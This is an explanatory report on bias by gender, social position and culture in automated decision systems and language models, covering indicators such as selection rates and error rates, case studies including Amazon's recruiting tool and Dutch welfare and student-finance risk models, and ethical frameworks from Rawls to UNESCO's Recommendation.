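# Bias by gender, social position and culture in AI decisions, and the indicators that detect it

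## What bias in an automated decision means

Bias in an automated decision is a systematic difference in how software treats people, or in what they get from it, associated with a characteristic such as gender, social position or culture. Employers, lenders, courts, hospitals and welfare offices all use such software. Researchers have studied the problem as a distinct field since the late 1990s, usually calling it algorithmic bias, but they still disagree on what the term covers. *Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026) applies it to outcomes that are prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate or otherwise disparate. A system can pass a test for one of these problems and fail a test for another, so testers need to know which one they are testing for.

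### Scoring models and language models

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or that scores or ranks people for someone who decides. It can be as simple as a points formula or as complex as a neural network. Official definitions also include software that only assists the person deciding. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) covers any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about employment. Its examples include scanning CVs for particular terms, scoring puzzle games, analysing a face or voice in an online interview, and directing job adverts to chosen groups. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers everything from fixed rules to advanced AI,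 including systems that write summaries for officials.

Most of the research so far concerns scoring models. A scoring model starts from features, which are recorded facts about a person such as income, grades or years in the last job. A formula turns the features into a score, usually an estimate of how likely an outcome is, such as a borrower repaying or a student dropping out. The operator sets a threshold, and the decision depends on which side of it the score falls.

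In machine learning, a developer fits the formula for a score to past cases with known outcomes, but some scores use formulas that were not fitted this way. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of the body mass index, which uses two features, weight and height. A doctor might treat anyone with an index above 30 as at risk of diabetes. The index tends to overstate the risk for tall people, so the formula errs against one group even though it was not learned from training data. The threshold is a separate choice that can also cause problems. A lender who thinks a bad loan costs more than a lost customer will set a higher threshold and refuse more people who would have repaid.

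A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers written requests, including requests to judge people. For example, a recruiter can paste in a CV and ask whether to invite the applicant, and the model returns a sentence, a mark out of ten or a ranking. Nobody has listed in advance the features it should use, so anything in the text can affect the answer, including the first name, the hobbies, the phrasing of the cover letter and the wording of the recruiter's own request. There is also no threshold to inspect unless the recruiter asks for a mark and sets a cut-off. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, stress that language models can represent people in a wider range of ways. A credit model represents a person only as a credit risk, while one language model can portray the same person as a patient,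 a tenant, a believer or a voter. A tester can learn a good deal about a scoring model from a log of past decisions, but less about a language model, because next month's recruiter may phrase the request differently.

### Three senses of "bias"

In statistics, bias is error that consistently leans in one direction. The US standards agency NIST, in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contrasts it with random error, which "balances out on the average". The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) describes a major US online lender whose pricing model rated women as riskier borrowers than their repayments justified, and the lender profited from the difference. Finding this kind of bias requires knowing what happened afterwards, in this case who repaid. NIST adds that the statistical definition does not cover the full range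 of risks. For example, a model can predict the outcomes of an unfair world without error. The philosopher Catherine Stinson argues in *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) that statistical bias can produce morally significant bias, and that the fault can lie in the algorithm as well as in its data. One of her examples is the algorithm that moderated British A-level grades in 2020.

Bias can also mean treating like cases differently. Researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to rank likely diagnoses for a patient whose shortness of breath came from a blood clot in the lung. It ranked panic or anxiety disorder higher when the patient was a woman, the Gender Equity Policy Institute reports. A paired test can detect this bias by giving a system two cases that differ only in a signal of group membership and comparing the decisions. But it can be hard to decide whether two cases are alike. Panic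 disorder is more common in women, so a defender could say the two patients were not alike. A critic would answer that they had the same symptoms and the same clot, and that a missed clot can kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* finds this disagreement throughout the literature. People accept that like cases should be treated alike but disagree about which similarities matter morally.

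The remaining sense, unequal results between groups, is the crudest and the easiest to check. If a system invites a smaller share of women than of men to interview, the results are unequal, whatever the reason. Checking this requires only a count of decisions, not knowledge of who would have done the job well. But the count alone can't show whether the gap is a fault. A hiring model is meant to distinguish between applicants, and the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027 accepts some "desired bias" as necessary to a system's objectives, in a passage quoted by the law firm Michalsons.

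Removing one kind of bias can create another. According to the Gender Equity Policy Institute, validation studies of two criminal-justice risk tools found that police rearrested women less often than men with the same score. If such a tool ignored gender, it would give a man and a woman with the same record the same score, and so pass a paired test, but it would overstate women's risk. The obvious fix is to score the same record differently for women, which would fail the paired test. No definition of bias resolves this conflict, so whoever runs the system has to decide which fault is worse, given what the score is for.

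### Harms of allocation and of representation

Researchers call the harm allocative when a system wrongly refuses someone a job, a loan or a benefit. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech software, describes representational harm as stereotyping, demeaning or erasing a community, which changes how the rest of society perceives and values it.

Engelmann and Susser sort representational harm by how it appears. Some is visible only in the aggregate. The Gender Equity Policy Institute notes that language models asked for an "intelligent" person mostly produce men, and for a "beautiful" one mostly women. Each answer may be acceptable on its own. Some harm appears in a single output, as when an image tagger gives a person a degrading label. Some is an absence, as when the system leaves a group out or gives it the symbols of a dominant group, erasing what was distinctive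 about it. Absences are easy to miss because a tester who reads only the output will find nothing to mark as wrong.

*Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of image generators, lists another harm, poor quality of service, in which a system works well for the group its developers optimised it for but badly for others. Speech software tuned for quick replies, for example, cuts off people with speech dysfluencies far more often than other speakers. If a benefits office uses that software to answer its telephone, the people it cuts off can lose their benefits.

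*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls biased allocation a direct consequence of biased representation, which seems too strong as a general rule. The lender's pricing model overcharged women without describing anyone in words, and a language model that writes stereotyped stories may or may not rank CVs unfairly, so its rankings need their own test. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of measures used in AI ethics, found that gaps between groups in outcomes, errors and performance are used to measure harms of allocation, representation and quality of service. Because the same kind of measure can apply to different harms, a tester should name the harm before choosing the measure.

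### Gender, social position and culture

Gender means the category, such as woman, man or non-binary, that a person lives in or that others assign them. It is the easiest of the three grounds to test because many records include it and first names often indicate it, though a form with only two options leaves out anyone who fits neither. Comparing people by gender matters more than comparing them by an arbitrary trait such as shoe size because gender affects many areas of life. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter from the same textbook as *Classification*, explains that gender has served as an organising principle for many societies. It can limit a person's access to work, education, credit and housing.

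Social position is a person's place in a social order, such as their class, income, parental occupation or caste. It also affects access to many things at once, but it is harder to measure. Income is often used as a substitute, but Birhane reports doubts about whether it is a reliable or valid measure of socioeconomic status. A doctoral student and a retired cleaner may have the same income but very different prospects. Parental occupation or caste would distinguish some of these people, but an employer may have no record of either.

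Bias in how a model portrays a culture, meaning the language, customs, beliefs and values that a community shares, is harder still to identify. Engelmann and Susser point out that the boundaries of groups shift and that members dispute them, so there is often no fixed standard for judging whether a portrayal is accurate, and no agreed authority to decide. They also argue that an accurate portrayal can help keep a group in a low position. They would rather ask whether a portrayal reduces people's ability to take part in society as equals. That is probably the better question, but it is much harder to measure, so researchers often compare a model's output with surveys of the group instead.

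US law protects people less against bias by social position and culture than against bias by gender. *Classification* lists race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth among the protected categories, but not class. Religion and place of birth cover only part of what people mean by culture. An employer may meet its legal duties and still run a system that screens out working-class applicants.

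### Decision against truth

Many indicators come from one small table, which sets the system's decisions against the truth. The technical report on AI bias from the international standards bodies, ISO/IEC (2021), puts it first among its methods of assessment, under the name confusion matrix. For a hiring system it looks like this:

| | Truly qualified | Truly unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| **System selects** | True positive | False positive |
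| **System rejects** | False negative | True negative |

A tester fills in one such table for each group and compares shares:

- The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who receive the favourable decision.
- The base rate is the share of a group that truly meets the criterion the system tries to predict.
- The true positive rate is the share of truly qualified people whom the system selects.
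- The false positive rate is the share of truly unqualified people whom the system selects.
- Precision is the share of selected people who are truly qualified.

The true positive rate and precision are both calculated from the number of qualified people the system selects. Dividing that number by all qualified people gives the true positive rate, and dividing it by all selected people gives precision.

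The terminology is inconsistent, and mistakes are common. The true positive rate is also called "recall" and, in medicine, "sensitivity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to have a trait, but the standard definition is a share of the people who lack it. The meaning of "positive" also varies. In lending, analysts often call a default the positive outcome, so a false positive is a borrower who would repay but whom the model predicts will default. Tables also differ in whether they put the true outcomes in the rows or the columns, and a course page from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, advises readers to check before taking any number from one.

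The bigger problem is knowing the true outcomes. An employer learns how the people it hired turned out, but not how the people it rejected would have done. It can calculate selection rates immediately and precision later, but the base rate and the true and false positive rates also depend on the people it rejected. The recorded outcomes may also be biased. If "qualified" means a good rating from a manager who underrates women, equal error rates against that rating are little evidence that the decisions are fair. When someone asks a language model which career would suit them, there may be no correct answer to compare against, which is one reason paired tests matter so much for language models.

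### Direct and indirect discrimination

Lawyers distinguish between direct and indirect discrimination, a distinction similar to the one between unequal treatment and unequal results. Direct discrimination means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a restaurant turns down a cook because she is a woman. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) matches it to the US term disparate treatment. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, arises when a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. For example, if an employer rejects every CV with a gap of more than a year, the rule doesn't mention gender, but it excludes more women than men where women take most of the career breaks for children.

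Software can discriminate directly or indirectly. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) describes a hiring tool that rejects women because it mimics the features of a mostly male workforce. If gender itself feeds the score, that looks like direct discrimination. If the tool instead uses hobbies or job titles common among the men, the discrimination looks indirect. Such features are called proxies because they carry information about group membership. Deleting gender from the data therefore doesn't rule out discrimination. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a survey of the technical field, notes that a model trained without the sensitive attribute may still have a disparate impact.

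*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) finds that technical papers often equate disparate treatment with the use of a protected variable, and disparate impact with any disproportionate outcome. Both definitions are wrong under US law. A developer who picks a proxy in order to treat women differently commits disparate treatment even without using the gender field. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) explains that unequal results are unlawful only if the practice serves no legitimate business purpose or a less discriminatory way of achieving that purpose exists. A gap in selection rates is therefore evidence to investigate, but it does not establish discrimination by itself.

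### Indicators and the order of work

An indicator is a defined quantity, calculated the same way each time, with a stated threshold that triggers action. For example, an operator might divide women's selection rate by men's every quarter and review the system if the ratio drops below 0.8. "The system seems fair to women" is not an indicator because it gives no quantity or threshold. The operator has to set the threshold before seeing the result, because someone who has already seen the gap can nearly always find a reason to tolerate it.

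The work goes roughly in this order, though a first calculation often sends people back to reconsider the groups:

1. Choose a standard: which sense of bias and which harm matter here, and what ethics or law demands.
2. Calculate the indicators that fit the standard.
3. Choose the groups to compare and the level of comparison, such as one vacancy or a whole company.
4. Test the model directly, with paired cases where the records can't answer the question.
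5. Find the cause of any gap and correct it.
6. Monitor the system in use, since the applicants, the model and the way staff rely on it will all change.

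## How gender, social position and culture enter a decision

Bias can enter when developers collect data, choose what to predict, pick features or set the threshold, and when staff use the result. It leaves different evidence at each stage, so a tester who knows what to look for can often tell where it entered. Most well-documented cases are scoring systems that operators have since withdrawn.

### Past decisions used as labels

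A scoring model learns from labels, which are the recorded outcomes of past cases. In hiring, a label is often an earlier human decision, such as whether a manager invited the applicant to an interview. Training adjusts the model's formula until its scores match those decisions as closely as possible. If managers used to turn down capable women, anything more common on women's CVs will be correlated with rejection in the data, and the formula will give it a negative weight.

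Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known case. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) draws on accounts from five people who knew the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models rated applicants from one to five stars and were trained on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. They gave little weight to programming skills, which applicants commonly listed, and favoured verbs that male engineers tended to use, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges.

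Amazon noticed the problem by 2015 and neutralised those terms, but it couldn't be sure that other words wouldn't have the same effect. It disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people almost at random. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Amazon kept a much reduced version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles, and a new team began another attempt with a focus on diversity. Dastin doesn't report the size of the gap or exactly which outcome the models predicted. The bias probably came from past decisions, but the shortage of women's CVs may have contributed.

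An accuracy check will miss bias copied from past decisions, because a model that reproduces those decisions perfectly gets a perfect score against them. A tester can instead look for heavily weighted words that have nothing to do with the job. A tester can also compare the model's gap in selection rates with the gap in the decisions it learned from, since similar gaps suggest copying.

### Groups missing from the data

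Even with sound labels, a model can fail people who barely appear in its training data. Training reduces the total error over all cases, and a small group adds little to that total. The model therefore fits the majority, and it either applies the majority's pattern to the small group or learns coincidences from the group's few cases. For example, according to the Gender Equity Policy Institute, the criminal-justice tools that overstated women's risk were built and tested mainly on men.

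Rotterdam's welfare fraud model shows how limited the data can be. The Dutch city built the model with the consultancy Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model used 500 decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions, to combine 315 facts about a person into a score between 0 and 1. Each year, officials investigated about a thousand of the highest-scoring people. Some investigations only checked documents, but others included home visits.

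The newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model file and the code from the city, which also disclosed the training data by accident. People under 27 made up nearly 7% of recipients, so a representative training set would have contained about 880 of them, but this one contained 52. Yet age affected the score far more than any other feature, and being young raised it. Those 52 cases were a poor basis for judging whether young recipients broke the rules more often.

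This is probably the easiest fault to look for. The tester counts the training cases in each group and compares the group's share of those cases with its share of the people the system will judge. To see which way the errors lean, the tester also needs error rates for each group, and these will be very uncertain for a group with 52 cases.

### A target that stands in badly for what matters

Developers can rarely directly predict what they care about, so they choose a target, a recorded measure they hope will stand in for it. This choice does harm when the target is a worse stand-in for one group than for another.

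*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses. The software was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted their medical costs. It did not use race. The researchers linked the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital to their diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims.

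The software looked fair when judged on cost, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so software that predicted cost accurately underestimated their need for care. To explain the lower costs, the researchers point to poverty, which can keep even insured patients from care through distance, transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system.

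The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same data to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The flare-up model's highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, modestly less than the cost model's 16.5%. The health research foundation NIHCM reports that the researchers later offered free help to remove bias from health algorithms.

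The study concerns race, but the mechanism should apply to any group that uses less of a service than it needs, including poor patients of any race. To detect it, a tester needs a second measure of what the decision is meant to address, one the developer didn't use as the target. The target is suspect if people with the same score differ on that measure by group.

### Proxies for group membership

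Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives the example of a postcode that correlates with ethnicity and so acts as a proxy for it. A proxy affects a group when the feature is more common in that group and the formula gives it weight. Suppose that living near one's parents adds ten points to a risk score, and that 60% of one group and 30% of another do so. The first group's average score rises by six points and the second's by three, even though the formula doesn't include group membership. Part-time work can likewise be a proxy for gender. In Spain in 2012, more than 80% of part-time workers were women, and the EU's Court of Justice found that a pension rule based on part-time work indirectly discriminated against women.

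From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO used a very simple formula based on three facts to decide whose grants to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents got higher risk scores. DUO scored more than 350,000 students this way. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), the formula labelled students with a non-European migration background high risk twice as often as students of Dutch descent, partly because students with that background tend to live closer to their parents.

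Distance from home is somewhat relevant, because students who live away from their parents get a larger grant and the agency wanted to catch false claims, but a relevant feature can still be a proxy. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. The university magazine Cursor reports in *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* that the government has since promised a further scheme for the damage done by unjustified home visits.

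In Rotterdam's model, language was the strongest proxy for ethnicity, and about 20 of the 315 features concerned it. Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training data, one in which everyone spoke poor Dutch and one in which everyone spoke it well. The model flagged people in the first copy 2.22 times as often as those in the second. People in financial difficulty were also more than twice as likely as others to rank as high risk. When the journalists combined several features, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to reach the threshold as a single Dutch man. They had no data on who had committed fraud, so they could not calculate error rates for each group. The city later accepted that the language features were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it pointed out that some Dutch-born residents also have poor literacy.

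In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax office's risk model used nationality directly. It contained the field "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" and gave non-Dutch applicants higher scores, Amnesty found (DutchNews.nl, 2021). The office should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014, but they still covered more than 1.4 million people in May 2018 (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents (DutchNews.nl, 2024). According to Lighthouse Reports, it remains unclear how much of this was due to the model, because the tax office also selected parents in other ways.

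The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. That November the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, imposed fines of €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). The problem continued after the fines. *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, describes an investigation in which the regulator questioned the legality of many other tax-office algorithms. The tax office thought the talk of illegality was exaggerated. At the regulator's urgent request, it submitted a plan in December 2025 for testing its selection tools. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) assesses that plan.

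A tester can recognise a proxy by a gap that remains after the developer deletes the protected field. The tester can also try to predict group membership from the remaining features. If that works, proxies are present, though the score may not use them. Changing one field at a time helps test whether it does. Parents in the Rotterdam data were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the whole data set. When Lighthouse Reports gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from features that go along with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. However, this method can create implausible people, such as a pensioner with a toddler.

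### The threshold and other design choices

A threshold can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in decisions. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves of the same width, and one group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher. A threshold that flags 10% of the lower-scoring group flags about 15% of the other, or 1.5 times the rate. With the same data and formula, a stricter threshold that flags 2.3% of the lower-scoring group flags 4% of the other, or about 1.8 times the rate.

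Rotterdam set its threshold at the top 10% of scores. Changing only the recorded gender from man to woman raised the average score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it put women above the threshold 1.25 times as often as men. When Lighthouse Reports gave everyone in the training data the profile of a migrant mother, more than 26% exceeded the threshold calculated from that data, and nearly 50% exceeded a lower threshold that the journalists thought was closer to the one in real use. A tester should therefore calculate the gap between groups at several thresholds, including the one staff apply.

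Developers also decide which checks to run. Rotterdam's code included a script that tested whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the top 10%. The staff handbook didn't mention the script, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. The city changed the features four times, then suspended the model in 2021. It told Lighthouse Reports that internal assessments had found bias it couldn't remove. The Rainforest Journalism Fund attributes the pause to criticism from outside auditors, and both may have contributed.

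### Use in practice and feedback

In the US health case, doctors corrected little or none of the bias, although operators often answer concerns about bias by saying that a person makes the final decision. The doctors reviewed patients above a lower threshold and could enrol those they thought would benefit. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

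Several organisations may also use the same software. If four employers each reject half their applicants independently, about 6% of people who apply to all four will be rejected by all of them. If all four use one model that gives each applicant the same answer, half will be. Stanford University (2026) describes a study of 4 million applications to an AI screening tool that found bias against Black and Asian candidates. Some candidates were also rejected from several jobs more often than separate assessments would explain, which the researchers call "systemic rejection". eWeek's *Stanford Study* reports that the 156 employers shared 42 models. A tester can look for systemic rejection by following applicants across employers, since no single employer's records will show it.

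Decisions become data for the next model. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and it could label only the people it had investigated as fraudulent or not fraudulent. Suppose men and women break the rules equally often, but investigators find a violation in 60% of cases that start from a tip and 20% of cases that start from a neighbourhood sweep. If most of the women in the data came from tips and most of the men from sweeps, a model would link being a woman with fraud. Officials would then investigate more women, and some of the results would enter the next year's training data. In Rotterdam, about half of the people in the training data had a recorded violation, compared with 21% in a random sample. Without some random checks, an authority has no good way to notice such a difference.

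### What each stage of training adds to a language model

The language models recruiters use have usually not been trained on the employer's past decisions. Their associations come first from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. If that text mentions women more often alongside junior jobs, the model gives that pairing a higher probability and reproduces it in its writing. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model without later preference training. They measured how male and how old the model's internal representation was for each of 3,495 social categories, such as intern or chairman of the board. Categories represented as older also tended to be represented as more male, with a correlation of 0.87 out of a maximum of 1. Eight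 other language models showed similar patterns.

Developers then usually train the model on human preferences. People compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This can remove insults and open stereotypes, but it can also add the raters' own assumptions about how a polite or competent person sounds. Raters judge single answers, so they are unlikely to notice a pattern that appears only across thousands of CVs. The psychologist Mahzarin Banaji, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*, compares the result to a layer of explicit thought over less accessible implicit thought. This is only an analogy, but models that pass bias benchmarks still discriminate in subtler tests, for instance by dialect. Outsiders can seldom trace a particular bias to one stage because companies keep their training methods secret,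 as Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* (2025) points out.

### Amplified, reversed and invented differences

Guilbeault and colleagues found that online images misrepresent the ages of women and men, which contradicts the common defence that these systems merely mirror society. They studied age because the images could be checked against an independent record, the US census. The census shows no systematic age difference between women and men at work, but in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, women were consistently younger than men. Among celebrities on the film site IMDb, the average gap was 6.5 years. In the production and service industries, Google Images showed men as older, although women were older in every census year examined.

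The researchers then had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations, using men's and women's names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The CVs with women's names described people who were 1.6 years younger on average and had 0.9 years less experience. When ChatGPT marked the CVs out of 100, older applicants scored higher. Young women scored higher than young men, but each extra year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's, or about one point over 30 years. That effect is small, although it could matter when an employer invites only the top few applicants. The model was marking CVs it had written itself, so the result does not show how it would treat real applicants.

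Models also exaggerate when they portray cultures. Penn State reports that more than 1,500 AI-generated personas used more stereotyped language about minority groups than real people of similar backgrounds did. In hiring, bias can run in the opposite direction from the familiar prejudice, and a tester who expects every model to repeat that prejudice could miss it. Newsweek's *AI hiring favors women over equally qualified men, study finds* reports that all 22 language models David Rozado tested were more likely to choose a woman's name on otherwise identical CVs. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) found little discrimination on average, but the same qualifications carried different weight for different groups.

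Models can also form stereotypes that have no basis in society. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, Princeton and Chicago, 2025) tested models with a hiring game that psychologists had used with people. In each of 40 rounds, the model filled a vacancy with an applicant from one of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, then learned whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job. The jobs fell into four classes according to how much competence and warmth they call for, including jobs that call for both (such as doctor) and jobs that call for little of either (such as janitor).

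The researchers measured segregation with a stratification index:

SI = average over runs of [H(U) − average over groups of H(p)]

Here p is the distribution of one group's jobs over the four classes, U is an even distribution, and H is entropy, a measure of spread. With four classes, H(U) is 2 bits. The index is 0 if every group's jobs are spread evenly and 2 if each group gets only one class of job. Random assignment scored 0.25 because 40 rounds never come out exactly even. People scored 0.84. The leading models of the time averaged 1.39, about the score if each group gets 85% of its jobs in one class and the rest in another.

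The models segregate the groups because they explore too little. After a Tufa succeeds as a doctor, the model hires another Tufa as a doctor instead of trying a Weki, who would have done as well. Which group ended up in which jobs varied greatly between runs, so the names themselves can't explain most of the pattern. With a 90% success rate, the employer loses nothing by sticking to what worked, so the game may exaggerate the problem. Lowering the success rate to 10% did reduce segregation. But the models also did badly when the groups really differed. After 40 rounds, they identified the best group for a job 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would, and 80 rounds brought no significant improvement.

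Newer and larger models segregated more than their predecessors, even though they did better on a standard bias benchmark made up of single questions. Companies have since replaced the models in the study, so the newer models need to be tested too. Asking the models to be fair helped only sometimes. Adding diversity to the stated goal worked much better and reduced segregation in almost all of them to below the level expected from random assignment, although it can reduce successful hires if groups differ, for example in education. For an AI agent that hires repeatedly and remembers the results, a tester needs to run long sequences of decisions with known success rates, because this bias develops over repeated decisions and a paired test of single CVs would miss it.

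## Ethical frameworks and what each asks to be measured

A framework that calls for "fairness" doesn't specify what to measure. The tester has to decide what would count as unfair in a particular service, then find a quantity that changes when it happens. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as unfair, a question moral philosophers debated long before software audits existed.

Suppose a publicly funded training scheme uses software to choose among 200 applicants, 100 from professional families and 100 from working-class families. In the first group 60 applicants meet the entry standard, and in the second 30 do. The software picks 48 of the 60, 24 of the 30, and nobody below the standard. Changing the parents' occupation on the form never changes a decision. The scheme would be fair under some theories of fairness and unfair under others.

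### Five moral ideas and the numbers they favour

Equal treatment means that a decision about an applicant depends only on what is relevant to that decision. The idea is attractive because people who disagree about class or taxation can still agree that a program shouldn't mark someone down for her father's job. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues expressed it mathematically by requiring that the difference in how a system treats two people be no larger than the distance between them on some measure of relevant similarity. Supplying that measure is the hard part. A paired test mostly avoids the problem, because the distance between its two cases should be zero. The indicator is the share of pairs in which the decision changes.

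The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1962 that a contest can treat everyone equally and still be unfair to people who never had a chance to prepare for it. He imagined a society that once recruited its warriors only from rich families and now picks them by a test of strength open to everyone. The rich still win nearly every place because the poor are undernourished. John Rawls's remedy, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), was fair equality of opportunity, the principle that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into.

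In machine learning, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) borrowed the phrase "equality of opportunity" for a system with the same true positive rate in every group. The training scheme passes that test too, at 80% for both groups, but it might not satisfy Rawls. Unless talent is twice as common in professional families, the gap between 60 and 30 qualified applicants is evidence of unfair opportunity that began years before anyone applied. A tester following Rawls should therefore report the gap in base rates next to the gap in true positive rates. The scheme can't repair the schools, and Rawls was writing about a society's main institutions rather than individual employers, but the government that funds the scheme can act on the gap in base rates.

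Luck egalitarians go further, because nobody chooses their talents either. G. A. Cohen argued in 1989 that justice should correct every disadvantage a person couldn't have avoided, leaving only the differences that follow from choice. If losing a place because of a parent's job is unfair, it is hard to explain why losing it because of a slow start in reading is fair, when both disadvantages come from the same home. The economist John Roemer turned this idea into a procedure that sorts people with the same circumstances into types, ranks each person within their type, and treats people of equal rank as having made equal effort.

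If the scheme filled its 72 places this way, it would take the top 36 from each group of 100. Selection rates would then be equal, which is why the impact ratio (0.5 in the original scheme) suits this view. But only 30 working-class applicants meet the standard, so six of the 36 would fall short. The true positive rate would rise to 100% for working-class applicants and drop to 60% for the others. Any choice of 72 people that equalised both selection rates and true positive rates would turn away more qualified applicants than the original scheme did.

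It is also hard to say what a person chose. A woman who left work for four years to look after a parent in a sense chose to, and a strict luck egalitarian might let her bear the cost. Elizabeth Anderson made this objection, among others, in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). In her view the aim is relational equality, a society in which people stand as equals and nobody dominates or degrades anyone else. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal illustrates this view well, because money was at stake but the state also treated innocent parents as fraudsters. Ratios between groups don't detect this kind of wrong, since a system that falsely accuses 20% of every group has a perfect ratio of 1. Relational equality favours absolute limits, such as a maximum number of false accusations per thousand honest claimants or a maximum wait for an official who can reverse the decision, although Anderson's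 theory doesn't supply the figures.

Charles Taylor argued in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992) that people form their sense of themselves partly through how others see them. A demeaning picture of their culture can therefore injure them even if they lose no job or benefit. A service that works well only in the majority's language also pushes speakers of other languages to give up their own. This argument supports measuring error rates for each language and dialect, and the share of a group's members who accept how the system portrays them. Members will disagree, and Susan Moller Okin warned in 1999 that protecting a group's customs can entrench men's power over the women in it, so it makes sense to report women's answers separately.

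### UNESCO's Recommendation and its tools

Governments have mostly avoided choosing among these ideas. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021), which member states apply voluntarily, explicitly covers gender, social position and culture. Under it, states should promote equal access to AI regardless of gender, language, religion, descent, ethnic or social origin, or "economic or social condition of birth", among other grounds. They should also be able to assess how AI affects poverty and the gap between rich and poor.

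In the chapter on gender, UNESCO asks governments to include a funded gender action plan in their digital policies, keep stereotypes out of AI systems, and make sure that AI closes existing gaps and doesn't widen them. Many of the gaps it lists can be measured, such as the wage gap and women's share of company boards and AI research teams, but it sets no targets for them. These measures also describe a society or an industry more than a decision system. For example, a company could have as many women as men on its research team and still sell software that marks down women's CVs.

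The chapter on culture contains a good deal about language but little about decisions on individuals. UNESCO asks governments to assess how translation software and voice assistants affect how people speak, since these tools could hasten the loss of endangered languages and local dialects. It also wants recommendation algorithms to make local content easier to find. It doesn't define an indicator for this, though the share of recommendations that are local works would be an obvious one.

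UNESCO called for indicators in the chapter on monitoring, with specific targets for disadvantaged groups, but left others to write the indicators. It also asked for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", but did not include fairness in that request.

UNESCO's ethical impact assessment, launched in December 2022 and written largely for buyers of AI, comes closer to measurement. The project team reports whether it tested the system on different groups, including intersectional groups, and whether accuracy or any other performance measure differed between them. The team also reports whether the data reflect the expected users and whether people in a precarious economic situation can use the system.

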